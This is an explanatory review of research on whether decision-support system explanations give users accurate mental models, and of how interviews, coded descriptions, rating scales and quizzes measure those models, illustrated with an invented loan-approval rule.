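# Do explanations from decision-support systems give users an accurate mental model of how the system works, and how is that measured?

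## Mental models of decision-support systems and what makes one accurate

A decision-support system is software that recommends a choice or predicts an outcome while a person makes the final decision. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. Many also show users an explanation of why the system gave a particular output or how it works in general. Designers hope these explanations will teach users how the system reaches its recommendations. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how a system works a mental model. Whether explanations make that model accurate is an empirical question, and it is difficult to test because nobody can observe a mental model directly.

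The earliest decision-support systems ran on explicit rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces explanation in AI back to rule-based programs such as Mycin, a 1970s medical system, and to attempts in that period to put a program's goals and strategies into words. The rules in such programs recorded what experts in the field already knew, so the system's logic tended to fit what its users already believed, as *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) points out. A neural network learns its own patterns from data and offers no such fit. Holstein and Satzger therefore separate a user's model of the domain from the user's model of how the system processes information. An experienced loan officer, for example, may have an excellent model of who tends to repay a loan but no model of how the software works.

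### The main kinds of explanation

A hypothetical loan system scores each applicant's income and debt from 1 to 5 and recommends approval when 2 × income − debt is at least 3. An applicant with income 3 and debt 4 gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the system recommends rejection.

An explanation by feature weights shows how much each attribute counted for or against the output. In the loan system, each point of income adds 2 and each point of debt subtracts 1. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a loan-approval study with 288 people and showed each attribute's contribution as a bar. They calculated the contributions with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a single output among the attributes, measuring each against an average case. If all combinations of scores are equally common, the average applicant has income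 3 and debt 3, so for the rejected applicant above, the income bar would have no length and the debt bar would show −1. The chart would be correct about that applicant, but someone who saw no other chart might well conclude that the system ignores income.

A rule-based explanation gives an if-then statement that holds for the case at hand and similar cases. Cau and Spano generated their rules with a method called Anchors, which calculates a precision and a coverage for each rule. Precision is how often the system gives the stated output when the condition holds, and coverage is the share of cases that meet the condition. In the invented system, the rule "If income is at least 4, approve" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 40%, since it applies to 10 of the 25 possible combinations.

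Explanations by similar examples show the user cases close to the current one, with the system's output for each. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, lists many that use them. Cau and Spano caution that such examples do not usually give direct insight into the model's internal workings. A user shown three similar applicants, for instance, still has to guess the rule that produced the output for each.

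A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the output. The usual definition, which *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) takes from earlier work, requires the smallest such change. For the rejected applicant, changing debt by one point, to 3, brings the sum to 3, and the system approves.

Decision-support systems that use language models can also give rationales, which are reasons for a recommendation written in ordinary prose. *Graphionale* (2026) examines how drawing these rationales as graphs affects people's decisions.

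### Using a system and knowing how it works

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and psychologists used the term "mental model" and defined it by its purpose. A mental model, in their definition, is whatever enables a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this definition was close to that of "knowledge" in general.

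Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, used the term "mental model" more narrowly, for knowledge of a system's components and internal processes that a person can "run" in the head with trial inputs to predict the output. They distinguished this from knowing general methods and being able to choose among them, and from only memorising sequences of actions, like the nearly meaningless strings that people typed into one university's computer system to print a file. They accepted that mental models can be messy. Learners pressed the clear key on a calculator several times when once was enough, and even experienced users disagreed about which key press made the machine calculate.

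Current usage is broader and distinguishes two kinds of mental model. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call a mental model functional when the person knows how to use something but not how it works in detail, and structural when the person has a detailed understanding of how and why it works. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. They describe functional models as covering how the system behaves and structural models as covering how it works internally. They also found studies whose assumptions fit neither kind, such as those that look for analogies or human-like pictures of the software.

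Only a structural model concerns the system's internal processes. A functional model is often enough to work with. For example, an officer who has noticed that the software does badly with self-employed applicants can allow for this without knowing why it happens. But understanding how a system reaches its recommendations requires a structural model, so evidence of skilled use is not enough to show whether explanations teach users this.

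Carroll and Olson describe a case that shows why predicting a system is easy to confuse with understanding it. A "surrogate", a term they take from earlier work on calculators, gives the same outputs as the real system, but not necessarily by the same process. Someone with a perfect mental surrogate would predict the system without error and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. They doubt that people often achieve this, since even a pocket calculator is hard to imitate completely, though partial surrogates are much easier to acquire.

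### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues describe an explanation's accuracy with two terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation describes the underlying system truthfully ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Other researchers use "correctness" or "faithfulness" to mean much the same as soundness.

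An explanation can be sound without being complete, and vice versa. "Debt counts against an applicant" is a sound but very incomplete explanation of the loan system. "The system approves when income is at least as high as debt" covers both inputs and every decision, but it is unsound because the system gives income twice the weight of debt rather than comparing the two scores directly.

Designers sometimes lower soundness deliberately because the real system is too complicated to show. The loan model that Cau and Spano built for their study was a random forest, which combined the results of 100 decision trees and used eleven attributes, more than any user could hold in mind. One common solution is to train a simpler model to imitate the complicated one and explain the simpler model instead, as Kulesza and colleagues did for some of the explanations in their study of a music recommender. The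 user then gets a clear explanation, but it doesn't exactly describe the real system.

### Right answers from a wrong model

Suppose a user of the invented loan system believes that it approves whenever income is at least 3. The user's rule and the system's rule agree on 22 of the 25 combinations of scores, or 88%. In the other three, the system approves income 2 with debt 1, where the user expects a rejection, and rejects income 3 with debt 4 or 5, where the user expects an approval. This user would do well in a forward simulation test, where the user predicts the system's output for a given case, without knowing that the system uses debt at all.

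Other users might hold other beliefs about the same system:

| The user believes the system approves when... | Agreement with the system | How the belief differs from the real process |
|---|---|---|
| income is at least 3 | 22 of 25 (88%) | Leaves out debt |
| income is at least as high as debt | 22 of 25 (88%) | Includes both scores but weighs them equally |
| 2 × income − debt is at least 1 | 20 of 25 (80%) | Has the right weights but too low a threshold |
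| income is 4 or 5; or income is 3 and debt at most 3; or income is 2 and debt is 1 | 25 of 25 (100%) | A list of cases with no weighing of scores |

Agreement with the system's outputs is a poor guide to how well a user understands its process. The users in the first two rows have the same score, although only one of them knows that debt counts. The user with the correct weights has the lowest score. The user with the perfect score has a surrogate, the list of cases, which would fail if the bank extended the debt scale to 6. For an applicant with income 4 and debt 6, the system calculates 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 and rejects the application, but the list gives an approval.

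The 88% figure also depends on who applies. If all applicants have an income of 4 or 5, the user who ignores debt is always right. If they all have an income of 3, and the five debt scores are equally common, the same user is right 60% of the time.

A user's mental model can match the explanation without accurately describing the system. Suppose the bank, to keep things simple, tells its staff that the system approves applicants with an income of at least 3. An officer who memorizes this rule would get full marks on a quiz based on the explanation, but would score 88% when tested against the system's outputs and would be missing half of the inputs the system uses in its reasoning. The officer learned the explanation correctly, but the explanation was unsound. A colleague who noticed from experience that debt matters, and answered accordingly, would lose marks on the quiz despite knowing more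 about the system.

A claim that users have "an accurate mental model" is incomplete unless it states what the researcher compared that model with. The system's outputs are the easiest standard to apply, because the software supplies the correct answers. A structural model concerns the system's reasoning, but a system such as a random forest of 100 decision trees has no short description of its reasoning to score users against. The researcher must then choose a simplified account as the standard, and the scores are only as sound as that account.

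### The hoped-for chain from explanation to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives the most explicit account of why explanations should help. In this account, users form a first mental model of the task and the system from instruction, then refine it through experience, including the explanations that the system generates. The hypothesis is that good explanations that satisfy users lead to a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust in the system and better performance with it.

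Each link needs its own measure, and Hoffman and colleagues keep these measures separate. Independent judges can assess the goodness of an explanation with a checklist, without involving users. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and it is supposed to lead to actual understanding, the next link in the chain. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later journal version of the work, adds that people may report satisfaction even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The bank's simplified explanation could easily have this effect because it is short, clear and easy to act on.

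Hoffman and colleagues worry more about the last link, between mental models and performance. If the chain holds, a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model, and researchers could skip examining mental models directly. Hoffman and colleagues call this a primary hypothesis for the field and warn against taking it for granted. They cite work on a simulated industrial process in which operators could perform well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. They propose first giving 10 to 12 participants tasks designed to bring out their mental models, then using performance as a substitute only if it correlates with the quality of those models. The 2023 version is more qualified in its account of the whole diagram. It describes the chain as an early model, meant to show where researchers should take measurements, and as "deficient" if read as psychology.

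### Every measure is an inference

Researchers can infer a user's mental model only from what the user says and does. Rouse and Morris reviewed the available methods and found that each suits some kinds of task and has important weaknesses. One common approach is to assume a mental model, calculate how someone who held it would perform, and adjust the assumption until the calculation fits the person's actual performance. A close fit is useful for prediction, but it does not identify the person's real model, because there are countless possible imperfect models and more than one may fit. In the first two rows of the table, for example, two different beliefs lead to the same 88%.

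Asking people to describe their mental models also has problems. Rouse and Morris report that air traffic controllers had difficulty putting their picture of the traffic into words, and that process-control operators acted differently from how they said they would. Hoffman and colleagues, however, argue that people can describe how they understand a system if the researcher gives them enough structure, such as a guided review of a task they have just finished. They still recommend using more than one method in any study, since a person may do well on one task and badly on another.

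Forty years after Rouse and Morris, researchers have more methods for measuring mental models but no standard one. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting, and observe that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. These methods could give very different results for the user who ignores debt. That user would score 88% on a prediction test over all 25 combinations, while a rating scale would record only how confident the user felt. Asking the user to describe the system would probably reveal the gap, but the researcher would still have to interpret why debt was missing from the description, since people also leave out what they think is too obvious to mention.

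## Asking users to describe how the system works

The simplest way to learn what users believe about a system is to ask them to describe how it works. Their descriptions can reveal beliefs that the researcher would not have thought to test, such as a loan officer's belief that the software checks whether an applicant has a steady job. Judging a description's accuracy is harder, because the researcher needs rules for deciding which parts match the system.

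### Ways of collecting a description

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods of drawing out a person's mental model and give the strengths and weaknesses of each. One, the prediction task, tests whether users can say what the system will do. The table covers the others and combines self-explanation with retrospection, because Hoffman and colleagues treat them as similar.

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Weakness |
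|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Says whatever comes to mind during a task | Gives rich information | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Thinking aloud with questions | Also answers questions during the task | Lets the researcher probe particular points | Depends heavily on the researcher's skill |
| Retrospection and self-explanation | Describes their reasoning or understanding after the task, sometimes while watching a replay | Gives rich information, and explaining helps people learn | People can overestimate their understanding |
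| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions after the task | Lets the researcher probe chosen parts of the model | Depends heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Diagramming | Draws concepts and the links between them | Can give a thorough picture | Can take a long time |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Shows which concepts the user connects | Gives little information about processes |
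| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own belief | Quick | People overestimate their understanding |
| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | Can help users notice their own mistakes | The researcher has to build in the errors |
| ShadowBox | Says what is good and bad about an explanation, then sees an expert's list | Quick | May not bring out the whole model |

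The methods differ in how much the researcher steers the user. In the original form of thinking aloud, as Block and Ragan (2020) describe it in *Micro-entries*, the researcher demonstrates the technique with an example and then stays quiet, apart from reminders to keep talking. In many later studies, the researcher asks more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged, with an AI system's help, whether claims were true. The researcher's script includes questions for participants who fall silent, such as why they checked the explanation and why they felt confident. Such questions show how people used an explanation, but a participant could answer all of them without saying anything about how the system works.

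The weaknesses of a diagram depend on who draws it. Users need instruction and practice to draw their own, according to Block and Ragan. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), the researchers extracted 89 concepts from about nine hours of interviews and drew the diagrams themselves. A link in such a diagram may reflect the researcher's interpretation of an answer as much as the user's belief.

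Glitch detection is unusual in having right answers. A researcher could insert the sentence "The system gives income and debt equal weight" into an otherwise accurate account of the loan system and see whether users object. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may protect a simplified belief with "knowledge shields", arguments that explain away the evidence against it. Kulesza and colleagues cite a field study in which people using software that predicted when office workers were available often tried to fit contradictory evidence into what they already believed.

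### Turning a description into a score

Propositional coding breaks a user's description into small claims and compares them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate it with a three-sentence expert account of a car's cruise control. They count ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions, which join concepts with a relation, as in "the control unit calculates the car's speed".

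The same steps work for the loan system, which approves applicants when 2 × income − debt is at least 3. An expert might write, "Income counts for approval. Debt counts against approval. Income counts twice as much as debt. A total of at least 3 leads to approval." A user might say, "It mostly looks at income. High earners get approved, and a steady job helps too." A strict coder would take two propositions from the user's description, that income counts for approval and that a steady job does too, and then compare them with the expert's.

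| | In the expert's account | Also in the user's account | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Income; debt; approval; a total of at least 3 | Income; approval | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Relations | Counts for; counts against; counts twice as much as; leads to | Counts for | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Propositions | The four sentences above | Income counts for approval | 1 of 4 (25%) |

These shares measure completeness, so the user's mistaken belief about steady jobs does not lower them. To measure soundness, the coder has to divide by the number of propositions the user stated. One of the user's two propositions is true, so soundness is 50%. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the two accounts could indicate completeness, but they do not specify which total to divide by. A user who said only "income counts for approval" would score 100% if the coder divided by the user's total, but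 25% if the coder divided by the other account's total.

Hoffman and colleagues remark that an explanation generated by the system could replace the expert's account. If that explanation were unsound, users could get full marks by repeating it, like the officer who memorised the bank's simplified rule.

### Whether truer and fuller explanations improve descriptions

Kulesza and colleagues used participants' descriptions of a music recommender to compare explanations that differed in soundness and completeness. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. Each named five artists for a playlist. The recommender first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched those artists, and chose 20 artists based on what those 15 users listened to. It then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by the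 20 artists, predicting what the participant would like from features such as tempo, loudness and key.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Everyone saw a full list of the song features the system could use, but the rest of the explanation varied by group.

| Soundness and completeness | How the explanation described the choice of songs | What else it included |
|---|---|---|
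| High, high | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, and an overview of the whole process |
| Medium, medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners and the system's certainty |
| High, low | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low, high | A tree with only one feature | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, and the overview |

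After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Participants also answered written questions at the end. The researchers counted a statement as correct if, for example, it named a feature the system used or said that the system chose the artist based on similar listeners. They counted a statement as incorrect if it named a feature the system didn't use or described the process wrongly. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

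Participants who received the most accurate and complete explanations achieved three of the top four scores, and only members of this group described the song-selection process correctly in the final questions. Most of the group with medium explanations scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected those explanations to work best and the more detailed ones to overload people. Nobody understood the recommender perfectly, and the highest score was 8.4.

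The result for song selection is partly due to the scoring. The researchers marked it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through a decision tree, but two of the groups had seen an explanation with only one tree. This is the right standard for a study of whether users understand the system, but it meant that participants in those groups could lose marks for repeating what they had read. They could still gain credit for saying that several features mattered together. The group with high soundness and low completeness is a better comparison because its members saw the same account of song selection as the best group. None of them described the process correctly, and their overall scores were among the worst. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that sound explanations can become too complex and that completeness may offset this.

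Three of the groups had four people and the other had five, so chance could easily have affected the result. If the explanations had made no difference, any particular group of four would take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time. Some group would do so about 12% of the time, which is the more relevant figure because the researchers had not expected this group to do best. Kulesza and colleagues describe their work as qualitative, and it is better evidence of what people misunderstand than of how much one explanation improves on another.

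*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger experiment with 124 participants, none of them computer science students. The software was an agent that played a simple strategy game by itself, rather than a decision-support system. It had learned by trial and error which of several objects a tank should attack to score the most points. Participants watched it make 14 decisions. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars, which show the agent's estimate of the points of each type it would get from each possible move. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

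At the end, participants described the steps in the agent's method. Dodge and Burnett (2020), two members of the team, say they chose this retrospection task and a prediction task from Hoffman and colleagues' catalogue because these seemed best suited to quantitative study. Participants received 25% for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximise its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They gained a little extra credit for finer points and lost a little for misconceptions.

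Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points on a scale where 100 was full credit, although scores within each group varied widely. Participants also seemed to learn different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

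These scores are weaker evidence about structural models than the term "mental model score" suggests. All four main ideas concern what the agent does or aims for, and an attentive viewer could work out without any explanation that it attacks enemies. Participants gave better evidence of insight into the agent's reasoning when they described a flaw that the researchers called paranoia. Because of how it had learned, the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants described this flaw. All eight had seen reward bars, which made it visible, but most people who saw the bars did not report it.

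Better descriptions did not always go with better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted the agent's next move least accurately, and those with no explanation predicted it most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to how much information participants with both explanations tried to consider.

### Misreadings that descriptions bring to light

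Descriptions are particularly useful for discovering unexpected mistakes. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. They all had a complete list of its inputs, but apparently did not assume it was complete.

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, found a different kind of misreading among ten oncologists from one hospital department. The system estimated the risk that a patient's lung cancer would return and explained each estimate by showing a few "influential" patients from its training data with similar clinical features. The oncologists practised thinking aloud on everyday tasks, watched a one-minute video about the system's purpose, and then thought aloud about two patients. For the first patient,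 they saw the risk score alone and then with its explanation. At the end, they answered five two-option questions, such as whether the system was confusing.

Seven of the ten participants said that the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood how it used examples. In the recordings, some thought that the system was merely repeating the medical record. Several oncologists mistook the examples, which were real patients from the training data, for all of the evidence. One asked whether the system had compared the patient with only the two others on the screen or with a larger group, when the model had learned from more than 1,000 patients. A questionnaire could have recorded the confusion without revealing this cause.

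The sessions lasted 13 to 18 minutes and nobody taught the oncologists how to read the explanation, so the results cover only their first encounter with it, and practice might correct the misunderstanding. Most of the oncologists spoke in English although their main language was Spanish, which may have limited what they said.

Much recent work collects descriptions without testing their accuracy. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about software that reads chest X-rays. They sorted 266 quotations into themes, the largest of which was users' mental models. One radiologist said that users need to know where the answers come from but not how the algorithms work in depth. The radiologists talked about systems they had used at work rather than a common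 example. The researchers did not compare the radiologists' comments with how those systems operate, so the interviews show what experts think users should know but not whether users know it.

### How much depends on the coder

Two coders could easily disagree about the loan example. The strict coder gave no separate credit for "It mostly looks at income". A more generous coder might accept it as a rough version of "income counts twice as much as debt", which would raise the user's score for propositions from 25% to 50%.

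Researchers usually test how consistent the coding is by having two people code some of the same material. In the music study, two researchers reached 83% agreement on two complete transcripts, and one of them then coded the rest. In the game study, two researchers agreed on 90.2% of the codes in a fifth of the descriptions before one continued alone. Agreement can be harder to reach when there are many codes. In *PatchLens* (2026), a study that adapted techniques for examining the inside of AI models to suit non-experts, two coders applied 23 codes to 183 written answers and settled 107 of the answers (58%) by discussion. That figure may overstate their disagreement, because an answer could receive several codes and the coders might have disagreed about only one.

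High agreement shows that two people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but the rules may still be poor. For instance, subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones gives the same score to someone who makes ten correct and five incorrect statements as to someone who makes five correct and none incorrect, although the first person knows more about the system and also believes more that is false. Anderson and colleagues tried several weights for extra credit and deductions, and the comparison between groups hardly changed, but this did not test their choice of the four main ideas.

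### Questions that teach

Asking users for a description can change the mental model that the researcher wants to measure. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people learn by explaining things to themselves, including when prompted. Explaining can also correct people's common tendency to overestimate their understanding. In the music study, for example, one participant asked whether the computer took a song's lyrics into account. When the researcher refused to answer, the participant reread the list of inputs and concluded that it probably did not, which she might never have checked without the interview.

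Block and Ragan recommend making use of this effect by having users write short entries throughout a session about the patterns they have noticed and why they think those patterns occur. The entries show when a belief changed and what the user was doing at the time, which an interview at the end would probably miss because people forget or misremember their earlier thinking. But the method also encourages users to reflect more than they otherwise would, so a good final description might result as much from the writing as from the system's explanations.

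A comparison group solves part of this problem. In the game study, participants in all four groups, including those who saw no explanations, had to give a reason for each of their 14 predictions. This requirement alone therefore cannot account for the difference between groups. It may still have raised everyone's scores, and explanations may work better for people who have to justify their predictions. A bank or hospital that installed the same explanations without asking users for reasons might see less benefit.

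Anjara and colleagues chose the think-aloud method because it avoids leading questions. They cite its developers, who argue that, with careful instructions, it slows people's thinking slightly without changing its course. But a researcher who stays quiet cannot ask why a user never mentions debt.

### Knowledge that people leave unsaid

People who think aloud can report only what they have in mind at the time. Anjara and colleagues accept that the method cannot capture unconscious processing and never gives a complete account. Block and Ragan add that people tend to stop talking when a task demands a lot of thought, so the recording may contain the least detail on the hardest cases. Some people also perform a task skilfully without being able to say how they do it.

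For these reasons, a false statement is stronger evidence of an inaccurate mental model than an omission is. An oncologist who says that the risk score comes from two other patients has a misconception that the developers can address. One who doesn't mention where the score comes from may have the same misconception, or may understand the method and be thinking about treatment.

Correct statements can also mislead the researcher, because users may repeat an explanation's wording without being able to apply it. A loan officer might say that income counts twice as much as debt only because that sentence was on the screen. The researcher could check by asking whether the system would approve an applicant with income 3 and debt 4. An officer who knows the threshold and can use the rule would calculate a total of 2 and answer no, but one who remembers only the sentence would have to guess.

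## Rating scales and knowledge questionnaires

Interviews take too long for a study with hundreds of users, so researchers often give users a fixed list of questions instead. They call this a questionnaire whether it is a rating scale, which measures perceived understanding (how well users say they understand the system), or a knowledge quiz, which measures tested understanding (how well users answer questions with right and wrong answers). The table shows both kinds of item for the invented loan system, which approves applicants when 2 × income − debt is at least 3.

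| Item for a loan officer | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the system reaches its recommendations" | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Perceived understanding; no answer is wrong |
| Can the system detect a false statement of income? | No | Knowledge of the system's limits |
| Does the system approve everyone with an income of 4? | Yes | Knowledge of the system's outputs |
| Does debt affect the recommendation? | Yes | Knowledge of the system's internal process |

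An officer who had memorised the bank's simplified rule, that the system approves incomes of at least 3, would probably claim to understand the system. The officer would know that it approves everyone with an income of 4, but would wrongly say that debt makes no difference.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to measure how well users feel they understand a system. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI*, users rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. One is that they know from the explanation how the software works. The other six are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the software, is useful to their goals and shows how accurate the software is. The total score therefore depends mostly on the other six statements, and a user who gave the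 one about how the software works a 2 and the rest a 5 would score 32 out of 35.

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements for measuring satisfaction. At a meeting of researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people rated each one as essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, but the raters generally considered the other eight essential or useful. Most of the raters were computer scientists or other researchers, so their judgements show what specialists think such a scale should contain.

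The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a set of statements correlate. A correlation is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If the answers to each of k statements vary by the same amount and have an average correlation of r, then alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For eight statements with an average correlation of 0.43, this gives 3.44 / 4.01, or 0.86.

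Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, which they consider excellent. They also report an average correlation of 0.71, which would imply an alpha of about 0.95, so the two figures are not very consistent. It is also unclear whose answers they used. They give the result straight after the 35 raters' judgements and mention no other data at that point. If it comes from those judgements, it shows that raters who thought one statement essential tended to think the others essential too. It would not show whether users' ratings of an explanation correlate with each other.

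Even a high alpha from real users would not show that their ratings were accurate. Suppose some loan officers found the bank's simplified rule convincing and rated every statement 5, while sceptical officers rated every statement 2. Alpha would be 1 even though the rule is false.

In a separate test, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control and phone navigation. Total scores averaged 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad ones. The 2018 report gives F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. F compares the difference between the two averages with the remaining variation in the scores, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the quality of the explanation had no effect. The two figures cannot both be right, because an F of 0.455 would give a p of about 0.53. An F of 4.55 would give about 0.08, so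 the decimal point is probably misplaced, but the 2023 version omits the figures that could confirm this. If the p-value is correct, the result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, although the difference was large, at 1.5 standard deviations.

The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as some errors, so volunteers could have marked them down without noticing the errors. The test therefore did not show whether users would give a low score to a clear but false explanation, like the bank's simplified rule, and repeating it with more volunteers would not show this either.

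### Rating one's ability to follow the system

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote survey statements that come closer to describing a structural model. Their 30 statements cover usability, transparency and simulatability, which is how well a person could reproduce the system's reasoning. A shorter version has five statements on simulatability. Users rate, for example, whether they could repeat the system's steps, and whether they could apply its reasoning to new problems without its suggestions. The second is close to a definition of internalisation, but ratings of it show only whether users believe they have achieved it.

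Answers to the five statements had an alpha of 0.81. The researchers left validation of the shorter version to later work. They divided its 14 statements into groups, one with only negative statements and the others with only positive ones, so the division may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording.

In the study, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as which drink a stressed commuter would choose at work. They saw suggested answers, each with a picture of a robot, and either one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote all the suggestions and explanations, so there was no working system for participants to understand.

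Participants still gave high ratings. Those who saw no explanations averaged 158 on the full survey, where the maximum is 210 and a neutral answer to every statement gives 120. Those who saw counterfactual explanations averaged 177 and were the only group to give significantly higher ratings than the group without explanations.

Wording also affected the scores. A sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer" scored 166, while a table showing the same percentage and the figures for the other answers scored 145, even though it contained more information. Silva and colleagues suggest that the sentence allowed people to imagine where the answer came from. If so, it raised perceived understanding by encouraging people to guess, incorrectly in this study, how the answer was produced.

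Ratings may be more informative when systems differ greatly in how much there is to understand. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 clinicians to diagnose patients from their symptoms and a photograph of the throat. The clinicians first used the Centor score, a familiar checklist that adds up points for age and symptoms, and then a mock-up of an AI system with one of three kinds of supporting information. After each case, they rated their understanding of the decision support with three statements on a 7-point scale (alpha 0.79).

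The Centor score received an average rating of 5.20. The mock-up averaged 4.97 with bars showing how much each visual sign contributed, 4.82 with similar cases and 4.68 with figures for the system's accuracy. Only the last two were significantly lower than the Centor score. This order makes sense, because clinicians can calculate the Centor score by hand, while accuracy figures don't show how a system works. But the clinicians still rated the mock-up with accuracy figures above the middle of the scale. They may also have rated the Centor score highly because they already knew it. The researchers did not test the clinicians' knowledge of any of the systems.

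Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, presents a scale for "subjective information processing awareness". The research includes studies of automated insulin delivery and AI-supported diagnosis. As its name indicates, the scale measures how users experience a system's processing of information, so a researcher would still need a separate test of what users know about the system.

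### Quizzes with right answers

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists an 11-question quiz about software that analyses lung scans. The software finds nodules (small growths) and estimates the probability that each is cancerous. Five questions were about finding nodules and six were about predicting cancer. Radiologists could answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know", and they received a point for each answer that matched the system's real capabilities.

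The 20 radiologists took the quiz before a short tutorial, after it, and again after assessing seven scans with the system's help. Their average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after the tutorial, which used three example scans to show what the system did well and where it made mistakes. Half of them also answered questions during the tutorial and received feedback, but their scores did not improve significantly more than the others'.

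Using the system brought no further significant improvement, with or without explanations. While assessing the seven scans, ten radiologists saw an explanation listing each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location, and the other ten saw only the system's output. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The radiologists could also learn little about the system from the explanations, because two expert radiologists, not the software, had entered the characteristics by hand. The participants did not know this.

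The improvement after the tutorial is hard to interpret because every participant received the tutorial, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions again. The scoring also treats "I do not know" as a wrong answer. Someone who guessed "yes" or "no" every time would average 5.5 points, almost the same as the group's score before the tutorial, while an equally uninformed colleague who answered "I do not know" every time would score 0. Counting wrong answers separately from "I do not know" would show how many radiologists had false beliefs about the system and how many lacked information.

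Ewals and colleagues' definition of a mental model includes how a system functions and how its parts affect one another. The quiz, however, tested whether radiologists had appropriate expectations of the system's capabilities and limitations, which make up a mostly functional model. A radiologist could learn which nodules the system tends to miss without knowing that one neural network finds nodules and another estimates the probability of cancer.

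A quiz could also include questions about internal processes. For example, the researchers could have asked whether the software calculated the probability of cancer from the four characteristics on the screen. The correct answer is no, but a radiologist who had seen those characteristics next to every prediction might well say yes. A yes would have revealed a false belief that the explanation had encouraged.

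### Whether ratings track knowledge

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) showed that people tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their finding is a reason to doubt that users' ratings of their own understanding closely match their quiz scores. If the two did match closely, researchers could rely on ratings and avoid writing a quiz for every system.

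*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after writing an explanation than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

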